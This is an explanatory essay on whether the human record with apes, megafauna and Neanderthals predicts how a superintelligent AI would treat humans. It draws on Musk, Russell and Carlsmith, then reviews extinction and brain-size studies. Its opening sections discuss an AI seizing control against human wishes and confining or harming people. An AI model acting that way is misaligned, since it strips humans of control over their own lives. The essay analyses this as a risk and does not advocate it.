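# What the Human Record with Intelligent Animals Predicts About Powerful AI Treating Humans

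## What is the argument that a powerful AI would spare humans as humans spare apes?

In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence, supporters of the sparing argument expect a very powerful AI to leave humans alive because humans, the most capable species on Earth so far, have left chimpanzees, gorillas and whales alive. Opponents see the same animals as a warning, because chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them and people would not enjoy being in that position.

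The argument concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) that AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. A superintelligence would therefore be extremely good at achieving its objectives, but the definition doesn't specify what those objectives are.

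The fear is that AI systems will take control of the world against human wishes. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) quotes two senior OpenAI researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who wrote that year that they had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI. The consequences of losing control are much less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some researchers think it could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, much as human control over the environment has threatened other species. The report adds that the result need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also notes that researchers have described the path from lost control to catastrophe only in broad strokes. Because the mechanism is described so thinly, the case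 that AI would harm humans and the case that it would spare them both rely a good deal on the comparison with animals.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans are the most capable species on Earth. (history)
2. Humans could kill every chimpanzee, and they do not. (history)
3. They hold back because chimpanzees are intelligent, social or interesting. (history)
4. An AI more capable than humans would have the same reason to hold back from killing humans. (AI)
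5. So such an AI would spare humans. (conclusion, about AI)

Hardly anyone disputes that humans are the most capable species or that chimpanzees are still around. The claim about why humans spare them is also historical, but it names a cause. Chimpanzees might be alive because few people have wanted the forests they live in, or because people like their faces. Counting chimpanzees can show that they have survived, but finding out why requires comparing them with species that were less clever, were less appealing, or lived in places people wanted more.

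Counting apes can't settle the claim about AI, which is about a machine's motives. Russell's 2019 essay, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car. Making it a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to keep interesting creatures alive. Either someone has to build that wish in, or the AI's training has to happen to produce it. Supporters of the argument that AI would spare humans have proposed both possibilities.

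### Who makes the argument

The argument's best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI. He made it in a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, while announcing a plan for an AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him as saying that such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". Shubhendu Vatsa's *Elon Musk Plans New AI Platform to Save Humanity from ‘Annihilation’* reports that Musk also said humanity could decide to hunt down and kill all the chimpanzees, but "we're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats."

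The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), paraphrased the idea as an AI that wants to understand *humanity*. That would be more reassuring than what Musk described, an AI that wants to understand the universe, in which humans are one item among a great many. Three months later, Musk partly answered this worry by arguing that humanity would interest a superintelligence more than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. Shin, reporting the remark, brought up a 1967 short story in which a computer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture for entertainment. The story is fiction, but it illustrates how an AI could keep people alive because they interest it and still treat them badly.

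The fullest version dates from February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Musk on the comparison. Patel pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they are not busy expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for them, and that "even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees, we've chosen not to do so." He did not accept that this was the best case for humans. He said an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, and he offered Iain Banks's Culture novels as the closest picture of a good outcome. Humans have never done nearly as much for chimpanzees, so their treatment of chimpanzees is not evidence that an AI would do this for humans. That part of Musk's prediction rests entirely on the AI having the "right values". Musk also told Patel that humans would not be in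 control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that all of this was a matter of probabilities, not certainties.

Musk's claim, then, is conditional. It covers an AI whose makers have succeeded in giving it curiosity about the universe as a goal. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 forum essay by someone who works on advanced AI systems, relies less on a goal that somebody chose. Its author expects a sufficiently capable system with access to enough human knowledge to come to identify with humans as its precursors, somewhat as people identify with chimpanzees, and to protect them as a result. (The author does not think this happens without effort. Human engineers would still have to guide the system towards it.)

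A commenter replied that chimps don't have a lot of rights. The author answered that the primatologist Jane Goodall worked tirelessly on their behalf. Another reader objected that Goodall's devotion did not come from being unusually intelligent, and that top mathematicians do not reliably become conservationists. Goodall shows that a capable mind can care about chimpanzees, but the sparing argument works only if the minds that hold power care about them, and keep caring when chimpanzees are in the way of something else they want.

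### The same apes, the opposite conclusion

Russell calls the opposing worry the gorilla problem, which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted by Scott Emmons, Russell notes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In January 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that people who build systems more powerful than themselves, without a way to control them, lose all say over their own existence, like chimpanzees facing humans. Dan Hendrycks adds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that tigers and gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends entirely on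 people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces these worries to a "second species" argument. Its single premise is that advanced AI would be like a newly arrived species that outmatches people, and its conclusion is that this is frightening. Carlsmith says the logic is very far from airtight, but values the argument as a prompt to intuition.

Both camps rely on the same analogy, so an objection to it weakens both. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. If the builders use that control well, humans could fare better than gorillas have. But the difference also makes the analogy less reassuring, because whatever sympathy people have for apes may depend on the fact that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, with similar bodies and recognisably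 similar social lives. A reader of *Are We Their Chimps?* raised this objection to the essay and saw little reason to expect a superintelligence to have a psychology like ours.

Musk has argued both sides. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that when one primate became much smarter than the rest, "it pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat." He said that few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and that they live in small corners of the world, in cages and zoos. Even their jungles, he said, are so limited that they are a sort of big cage. Musk called this one possible outcome for humans.

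The two remarks are compatible because they are about different things that can happen to an animal. People can be glad that chimpanzees exist and hope to protect their habitats, and still have pushed them into a few small patches of forest.

### Four levels of sparing

To spare a species, as the word is used here, is to leave it alive by choice when killing or displacing it was possible. That covers at least four outcomes:

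- the species survives;
- its numbers hold;
- the stronger party treats individuals well;
- the animals run their own lives.

Chimpanzees pass the first level and have trouble with all the others. The species survives, and nobody in power proposes to end it, but its numbers have fallen. People have shot chimpanzees for meat and kept them in cages. Wild groups still decide when to move and whom to follow, but people decide where the forest ends, and a group has no say in whether its forest becomes a plantation. An animal can also do well on one level and badly on another. A zoo chimpanzee with devoted keepers may eat better and live longer than a wild one while controlling almost nothing in its life.

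The levels are very different when applied to humans. If billions of people died and a few thousand lived on a reserve, the species would have survived, but most listeners would not take that as what "spare humanity" means. Musk and Russell could both be right, at least about the apes, because they address different levels. Musk's 2023 remarks about chimpanzees support survival, plus an aspiration to protect habitat. Russell's gorilla problem is mainly about running one's own life, which Musk in 2026 expected humans to lose anyway.

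One critic of *Are We Their Chimps?* made nearly the same division without naming it. The critic argued that people care about other things much more than about chimpanzees, and would happily give up chimpanzee wellbeing, population size and self-determination to get those things. On the essay's own analogy, a takeover by superintelligence would therefore not be a great outcome for humans. That seems correct even if every premise of the sparing argument is true.

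### Alive, but not spared

An animal can be alive today without anyone having spared it. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but they never had the power to decide the fate of mice, so mice don't owe their survival to chimpanzee restraint.

For most of the time humans and chimpanzees have coexisted, humans could not have wiped chimpanzees out. A reader commenting on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Chimpanzees' survival before then is not evidence of human mercy. The relevant evidence comes only from the short period in which people have had the weapons, roads and numbers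 to exterminate them.

Other animals, such as the fish of the deep ocean, survive because killing them has never been worth the trouble. People have no preference about whether these animals live or die. Such indifference can keep a species safe for a very long time, but it offers no protection once someone finds a use for the animal or the place it lives.

Part of Musk's case in 2026 rests on this kind of safety. When Patel asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than humans, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical, and would destroy the information humanity carries. An AI that wanted to keep that information would have a reason to spare humans. The small gain in robots would protect humans from a wholly indifferent AI only as long as the gain stayed small.

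### What a record with one powerful species can show

Humans have dominated thousands of other species, but they are the only dominant species in the record. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this a "sample size of 1", and its author, who admits to not being an expert, looked for more cases. Chimpanzees share territory with lions and leopards but do not dominate them, and the cats kill chimpanzees fairly often. The author knew of no general pattern in which the smarter animal wipes out the less smart one or controls the local ecosystem. The difference between humans and other animals looks more like a threshold than a gradual progression. Several readers identified that threshold as culture, the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. The author considers it an open question whether AI will cross a second threshold of that kind.

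The human record covers many kinds of animal but only one powerful species. It is like one doctor's files on ten thousand patients, which would show which patients that doctor treats well but be nearly useless for predicting the next doctor. The record can show which kinds of animal have done well under humans, and it can refute sweeping claims. Living chimpanzees are enough to disprove the idea that a more capable species always exterminates a less capable one, and a single clever, sociable species that humans had wiped out would disprove the idea that cleverness and sociability guarantee safety. But the record cannot show how much powerful species differ from one another, and a civilisation descended from tigers, for example, might have treated apes quite differently.

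The living apes are also a biased sample, because they exclude the species that humans destroyed. Russell's 2019 essay mentions both the chimpanzees and other species that survive because humans allow it and "all those species that we have already wiped out". Spencer Greenberg (2024), in *Human evolution and AI evolution*, a podcast episode with Patel, notes that there were once several human-like species and now there is one. He asks why the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos were spared if some of those human-like species wiped each other out. The animals closest to us in intelligence were other kinds of human, and all of them are extinct. A fair test of human restraint would have to count how many of the intelligent species alive before humans became powerful still survive.

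## What happened to large animals and other human species as modern humans spread?

Over roughly the last 50,000 years, as modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) spread from Africa across the world, most of the largest land animals died out, and so did every other human species. Biologists call large animals megafauna, usually defined as those with an adult weight of at least 45 kg, though some studies use 10 kg.

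### The losses

Very large animals had the highest extinction rate. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. The survivors are three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Losses were lower among smaller animals. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) reports that about half of all mammal species of 45 kg or more died out over 120,000 years, and a third of those of 9 kg or more. Hardly any species between 1 and 9 kg died out.

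Few groups fared worse than the elephants and their extinct relatives, such as mammoths and mastodons. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, count 17 species alive 126,000 years ago and two today. (Svenning and colleagues count three living species because they treat the African forest elephant as a separate species.) Members of the group had lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many ice ages. Both continents have had none for most of the last 10,000 years.

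Living elephants are clever and sociable, and their extinct relatives probably were too, so those qualities did not guarantee survival. This example can't show whether a large brain improved a species' odds, which is a statistical question. Most ape and monkey species survived, 407 out of 430 by Andermann and colleagues' count, and their extinction rate stayed low until about 7,000 years ago. But mainland southern Asia lost several kinds of orangutan, and China lost a gibbon within the last few thousand years.

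The losses also varied greatly from place to place. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature species by species and identified 177 mammals of 10 kg or more that disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table combines the paper's counts with dates from Svenning and colleagues. The counts add up to 206 rather than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent.

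| Continent | Large mammal species lost | When the losses came | First humans to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Scattered, some within the last 11,700 years | Humans evolved there |
| Asia | 38 | Region by region, 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | Earlier human species |
| Europe | 19 | Region by region, 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | Earlier human species |
| Australasia | 26 | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Modern humans |
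| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | Modern humans |
| South America | 62 | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | Modern humans |

Islands mostly came later. Madagascar's large animals died out about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago.

Africa's low losses matter for the sparing argument because chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all live there. Sandom and colleagues found that no country in sub-Saharan Africa had lost more than 13% of its large mammal species, while Uruguay had lost 78%. Researchers have several explanations for the difference. Africa's animals evolved alongside human hunters and may have adapted to them, the most vulnerable species may have died out much earlier, and diseases may have kept human numbers down. The African apes live on the continent where large animals in general survived best,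 and none of these explanations involves people valuing apes.

### The survivors declined too

A species can reach the first level of sparing, survival, without reaching the second, which is that its numbers don't fall. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) studied the second level using the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals.

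The method needs the genome of only one animal per species. Every mammal inherits two copies of its genome, one from each parent. The more the copies differ at a given stretch, the longer ago they split from a shared ancestor. That ancestor tends to be more recent in a small population than in a large one. So the pattern of differences along a single genome gives a rough history of how many animals were breeding at different times.

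Populations of 126 of the 139 species (91%) trended clearly downward over the whole reconstructed history. Only the springbok, a southern African antelope, had a rising trend, and it was too small to distinguish from no change. In the overall trend that Bergman and colleagues fitted, populations shrank by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and then by about 89% in the last 50,000 years. Larger species declined more steeply.

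The team then tried to separate the effects of humans and climate in two ways. First, they fitted a model to each species that linked its population size to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, and used it to predict the population over the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good for the first 25,000 years, then got steadily worse. In the last 25,000 years, the models predicted far more animals than there were.

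Second, they compared 32 models by how well each predicted data points they had held back. Twelve models used only climate, four used only the arrival of modern humans in each region, and sixteen used both. The best model used human arrival alone, with a decline that began slowly and sped up. The best combined model fitted the known data slightly more closely but predicted the held-back points less well, which usually means a model is fitting noise.

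A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The previous warm period, about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, had a climate much like today's but far more large animals.

The tests have limits, most of which Bergman and colleagues acknowledge. Their climate data were annual averages, and their time windows were too long to capture a sudden cold spell. A population that splits into separate groups can look as if its size has changed, though it would be odd for so many species to split at about the same time. The most awkward result is that the downturn in the Americas started before the earliest known arrival of people. The team suggests that either the cooling climate began the decline and people continued it, or people arrived earlier than the known dates.

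Bergman and colleagues also estimated that the world had about 1.1 billion wild large mammals before 100,000 years ago, including species now extinct, and has about 80 million today. They acknowledge that converting genetic data to head counts involves a lot of guesswork, and an alternative calculation gave a past total of 95 billion. Both estimates imply an enormous fall.

### Humans, climate or both

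Much of the evidence that humans caused the extinctions is that large animals died out at different times in different places, roughly in the order that modern humans arrived. Andermann and colleagues estimated from the fossil record when mammal extinction rates jumped. The first two jumps, at about 64,000–32,000 and 16,000–9,500 years ago, overlap with the settlement of Australia and of the Americas. Sandom and colleagues compared 229 countries and regions and found that the history of human settlement accounts for 64% of the variation in losses, while the best climate model accounts for 20%. South America lost much of its megafauna, while sub-Saharan Africa kept nearly all of its megafauna through similar climate changes.

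Earlier ice ages are a problem for the climate explanation. Several were at least as severe as the last one, but Svenning and colleagues point out that none of them selectively wiped out large animals. Many of the lost species also ate varied foods and lived in a wide range of climates. Some died out in the fairly stable conditions of the last 11,700 years, after surviving much harsher conditions.

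Some of the statistical evidence that humans caused the extinctions is weaker than it sounds. Andermann and colleagues report that human population size predicts past mammal extinctions with 96% accuracy, compared with about 64% for global temperature. But a model with a constant extinction rate is already 59% accurate, so that is the effective baseline. Human population has also mostly risen over time, and anything else that rose over the same period would predict extinctions well. Still, temperature was only about five percentage points more accurate than the constant-rate model.

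The case that climate caused the extinctions is strongest in the north. Woolly mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses lived in cold country that changed greatly as the ice retreated, and even Sandom and colleagues found a link between temperature change and extinction in Eurasia. They suggest another reason for the link, which is that the coldest areas had been refuges from earlier human species until modern humans got there. In Australia, some researchers argue that a long drying trend had wiped out many species before people arrived. Nobody has found a site in Australia or New Guinea where people killed megafauna. ABC Color's *Desaparición de megaherbívoros africanos* (2026) reports that the decline of Africa's giant plant-eaters began 7.2 million years ago, long before human hunting.

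Poor dating makes this harder to settle. Svenning and colleagues write that where modern humans were the first humans to arrive, well-dated extinctions always happened around the time they arrived or later. That leaves out the poorly dated extinctions, and about a third of Australia's extinct megafauna have no dates at all. The lack of kill sites is also ambiguous, because few kills would leave traces that last for tens of thousands of years, and archaeologists disagree about how many kill sites to expect.

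*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, recorded which cause of the extinctions each paper favoured. Eighty-two papers (23%) attributed them mainly to humans, another 82 (23%) to climate, and 71 (20%) to a mixture, while about a third named no main cause. The results varied a good deal by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers blamed humans and 17% climate. In journals of Quaternary science, the study of the last 2.6 million years, 15% blamed humans and 31% climate. Most archaeology papers (58%) named no main cause.

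The papers ask different questions, so a tie in their number does not mean the evidence is evenly balanced. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to humans, as do nearly all island studies. Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly attribute them to climate. Archaeologists digging at one site see how little evidence survives there, while ecologists comparing continents see a pattern that a single site can't show. The global studies are not entirely independent, though, because Svenning co-wrote the Sandom and Bergman papers, and Faurby co-wrote the Sandom and Andermann papers.

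The worldwide pattern is very hard to explain without people, who were probably the main cause overall. For many individual species, especially in northern Eurasia and Australia, there is too little evidence to be confident.

The cause of the extinctions affects what evidence the sparing argument can use. If people caused most of them, chimpanzees are unusual among large animals in having survived alongside humans, and their survival needs a special explanation. If climate was the cause, the loss of the mammoths is not evidence against human restraint, but we also can't credit restraint for the animals that survived that period, since people may not have had the power to wipe them out. The mixed view, that both contributed, implies that a powerful newcomer can end a species under stress by adding only a little pressure.

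None of these views involves anyone deciding to spare a species. A band of hunters 13,000 years ago did not know how many mastodons lived in North America, so they could not have decided to keep the last thousand alive or to exterminate the species.

### How hunters can end a species without meaning to

Large animals breed slowly. An elephant carries one calf for nearly two years and then cares for it for several more. Hunting that wouldn't harm a rabbit population can drive a species like that extinct.

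In a hypothetical population of 1,000 animals, births exceed natural deaths by 3% in an average year, which adds 30 animals. Hunters kill 5%, which removes 50 and leaves 980. If the rates don't change, the number left after *t* years is 1,000 × 0.98^*t*, or about 817 after ten years, 668 after twenty, and 500 after 34.

Someone who hunted for all 34 years would have seen the population fall by half. But each year it fell by only one animal in fifty, which is hard to notice when some seasons are better than others. The hunter's grandchildren would start with 500 animals and have no reason to think that number was low. After a century, about 130 would be left. This could happen without anyone wanting the species gone or taking more animals than earlier hunters did.

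The example leaves out two things that could save the animals. First, a thinner population often has more food per head, so it may breed faster. The decline stops if growth rises above 5%, so the example ends in extinction only if 3% is close to the fastest rate the species can manage. Second, hunters who lived on this one species would go hungry or leave as it ran out, and the survivors would recover. But people who can live on deer, fish and plants can go on killing any giants they meet, however rare the animals become.

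Svenning and colleagues report that simulations of hunting, based on the known relationship between body size and breeding rate, produce the extinction pattern seen in the fossils, with the largest species dying out first. In some models in the extinction literature, slow-breeding species die out even when hunters kill mainly the young.

The arithmetic also helps with an old objection. The geoscientist Paul Martin, who revived the overhunting theory in the 1960s, imagined people sweeping through the Americas and killing everything large in short order. Critics replied that people and megafauna shared some regions for thousands of years, and they were right. In South America, sites where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years. But slow declines are compatible with overhunting. If a population grows at 3% a year and hunters take 3.1%, it takes nearly 700 years to halve, and a population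 of a million would need almost 14,000 years to fall to its last animal. (Real hunting pressure was never that steady, of course.)

Growth layers in a mastodon's tusk show how old the animal was when it matured. Over the last thousand years before they died out, American mastodons matured at younger and younger ages. Hungry animals mature late, so these mastodons were probably not short of food. They would be expected to mature earlier if hunters were thinning the population.

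Interest in the animals did not prevent any of this. Prehistoric artists in many parts of the world drew mainly the largest animals they would have met, and Svenning and colleagues take the drawings as a sign that people respected and valued these animals. The people who painted mammoths evidently found them interesting but still ate them, which counts against Musk's expectation that an AI will keep humans because it finds them interesting.

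### Neanderthals, Denisovans and the people of Flores

Neanderthals are the best known of the other human species alive 100,000 years ago. They were the dominant humans in Europe for more than 200,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025) note in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*. Researchers have abandoned much of their earlier low opinion of Neanderthals, according to National Geographic's *The last days of the Neanderthals*. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made complex tools and hunted big game. They may also have spoken, though researchers still dispute how well.

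Modern humans were hunting in Europe north of the Alps by 45,000 years ago, so they shared the continent with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years. The overlap may have been much longer in north-western Europe, where a Nature Asia summary puts it at up to 500 generations for one group of late Neanderthals, or about 12,500 years at 25 years a generation. The amount of contact is less clear. TerraDaily reports that genetic comparisons point to early interbreeding in eastern Europe, while Discover Magazine's *New Models Reveal If Neanderthals and Modern Humans Ever Met* finds little fossil evidence that the two species ever met in Spain or Portugal.

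Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly had children together. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa get roughly 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different pieces, so a larger part of the Neanderthal genome survives across humanity. But no Neanderthal population exists today, so Neanderthals do not meet the first of the four levels of sparing.

Denisovans lived in Asia, and scientists know them mainly from their DNA. Geneticists identified them in 2010 from a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia, and in 2025 researchers matched a large skull from Harbin in north-eastern China to the same group. Denisovans also interbred with modern humans, and their DNA makes up a few percent of the genomes of Aboriginal Australians and people from New Guinea, and a much smaller share in East Asians. Nobody knows when the last Denisovans died or what killed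 them.

*Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Its known bones are between about 100,000 and 60,000 years old, and the latest stone tools that archaeologists attribute to it are about 50,000 years old. Modern humans were passing through the region on their way to Australia at around that time, so they may have caused its extinction. But there is no direct evidence that the two species met, and drought or a volcanic eruption could also have been responsible. Nobody has recovered DNA from the bones, so researchers can't yet test directly for interbreeding.

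### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Explanations of why the Neanderthals died out have often reflected the fears of the period when they were written, as Sahlins and Osborne (2026) describe in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*. Treating the Neanderthals' fate as a preview of life under a superintelligence may reflect present fears in the same way. But there is considerable recent evidence, and much of it concerns how far modern humans were to blame.

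One explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that there were too few of them. Small, isolated groups tend to lose genetic diversity, and a run of bad luck can wipe them out. *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* (Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities) describes genetic work showing that late Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus were very similar, and a statistical reconstruction in which their numbers crashed between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) links an earlier population decline to a colder climate.

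In June 2026, however, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) reported on Neanderthals from the Meuse Basin in Belgium and France. According to *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026), the team had DNA from 27 individuals who lived between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago, and found almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. Benjamin Peter, a co-author of the study, told Day that this population "does not seem to be dying out". The Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* describes a larger and better-connected population than the inbred groups known from Siberia.

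The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. A population descended from a few founders can have little genetic variety even if its members avoid having children with their cousins. But the Meuse results make inbreeding a poor explanation for the extinction in that region.

Climate alone also looks too weak to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, simulated the Neanderthals of Spain and Portugal and found that severe cold spells greatly reduced their numbers but wiped them out only if the population was already fragile. In 15,520 runs of a newer model covering all of Europe, climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large, as Anthropology & Primatology (2026) reports in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*.

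Competition with modern humans is the obvious alternative explanation, and it may not have required modern humans to be superior. The 2025 preprint *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* describes another simulation of Ice Age Europe, in which bands of both species lived on what the land could support. The arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely even when the simulation gave them no advantage. How well groups were connected mattered most for both species, probably because a valley emptied by a bad winter could be resettled only if neighbours could reach it. After modern humans arrived, they were sometimes the neighbours who resettled it.

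Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, reached a similar view by mapping where each species could have lived. The best areas for Neanderthals were less well connected than the best areas for modern humans. Burke told ScienceAlert that networks between groups "act as a safety net", because groups in trouble could exchange information, form partnerships and temporarily use other groups' territory. According to SciTechDaily, Burke's team concluded that neither climate stress nor direct competition is enough by itself to explain the replacement of Neanderthals.

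The gentlest explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that modern humans absorbed them through interbreeding, which requires no killing. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) assumes that Neanderthals numbered only a few thousand and that modern humans outnumbered them ten or a hundred to one. In the model, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal tribes and having children with them, which replaces nearly all of the Neanderthals' genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years (quoted in The Debrief).

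The Meuse Neanderthals don't fit that account. They had no detectable modern human DNA after up to 500 generations of possible overlap, so absorption was not happening there, yet their population still disappeared 40,000 years ago. Absorption may explain part of what happened elsewhere, particularly where Neanderthals joined modern human groups and left DNA in people alive today.

Violence is hard to confirm or rule out. A Neanderthal skeleton from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a cut on one rib that a thrown spear could have made, but we can't tell from the wound who caused it or whether it was an accident. There are no known mass graves or battlefields from the period, but so few Neanderthal skeletons have been found that even regular fighting could have left almost no trace.

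The best current reading is that Neanderthals were thinly spread, the climate repeatedly reduced their numbers, and they stopped recovering after modern humans arrived. On this reading, modern humans were a large part of the cause, but they need not have hated Neanderthals or set out to replace them. It also makes Neanderthals an imperfect precedent for humans meeting a superintelligence, because one of the two species disappeared even in the simulation that gave the newcomers no advantage.

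## Does a larger brain make a mammal safer from humans?

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and still disappeared, but one species can't show whether a large brain usually helps. Biologists have compared hundreds of mammal species, and their results seem to contradict each other. Mammals with large brains for their body size were more likely to survive the prehistoric extinctions, but among mammals alive today, they are more likely to be endangered.

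The sparing argument assumes that humans hold back from killing chimpanzees because chimpanzees are intelligent, social or interesting. If humans spare intelligent animals in general, larger-brained species should have done better under human power than similar species with smaller brains. But that pattern wouldn't prove that humans spare intelligent animals, because a larger-brained species could also do well by hiding from hunters or by finding new food when farmers clear its forest.

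### Relative brain size

An elephant has a bigger brain than a mouse mainly because it has a bigger body. Biologists therefore use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the brain they would expect in a mammal of that weight. The usual formula is:

expected brain size = *a* × (body weight)^*b*

Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from many species, and often put *b* between 2/3 and 3/4. If *b* is 3/4, an animal 16 times as heavy as a typical mammal should have a brain 8 times as large. If its brain is 10 times as large, that is 25% larger than expected.

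Brain sizes are easiest to compare when two animals weigh the same. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* describes the Barbary macaque, the monkey found in Gibraltar, and the siamang, a gibbon. Both weigh about 11 kg, but the macaque's brain weighs 95 g and the siamang's 123 g.

Brains don't fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skulls of extinct species, often on a digital model. In mammals, this space, called the endocast, closely matches the size of the brain that filled it.

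Relative brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Species with relatively large brains invent new behaviours and use tools more often, and they settle more successfully when people move them to new places. But some biologists doubt that total brain size tracks flexible behaviour closely, because brains of the same size can differ in their number of neurons and in which parts are large. Humans also do not have the largest brains of any animal, even in proportion to body weight.

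### The species that died out had smaller brains

*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. In a regression that adjusted only for body weight, the survivors' brains were 83% larger on average. The gap fell to 53% when the analysis also grouped species by order (a large group such as the primates or the carnivores), and to 14% when it corrected for the whole family tree.

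The correction is needed because related species are not independent cases. Suppose ten species of giant ground sloth all had small brains and all died out. The sloths also inherited slow breeding and a home in the Americas from their common ancestor, and either could have caused all ten extinctions. The ten species are therefore closer to one piece of evidence that small brains are dangerous than to ten.

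This is roughly what happened in the data. The extinct species with the smallest relative brains came from four orders: sloths and anteaters, armadillos and their relatives, an extinct group of South American hoofed mammals, and the Australian marsupial order that includes kangaroos. These orders lost nearly all their giant species. The largest extinct armadillo relative in the sample weighed about 1.5 tonnes, while the largest living one weighs about 7 kg. Animals in these orders also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the extinctions were most severe. The simple regression compares them with antelopes and bears elsewhere, so an apparent effect of brain size can really come from geography or some other inherited trait. Grouping species by order removes part of this problem, and accounting for the full family tree removes more.

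Dembitzer and colleagues give all three figures partly because extinction is not an inherited trait, so the uncorrected comparisons also have some meaning. But the 14% gap, which is unlikely to be due to chance, is the best guide to whether a larger brain helped an animal compared with otherwise similar ones.

Body size mattered far more than brain size. A model with body weight and ancestry accounted for 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to 84%. Living elephants have larger brains for their size than the American mastodon had, which fits the theory, but the group that includes elephants and their extinct relatives was large-brained as a whole and still lost most of its species.

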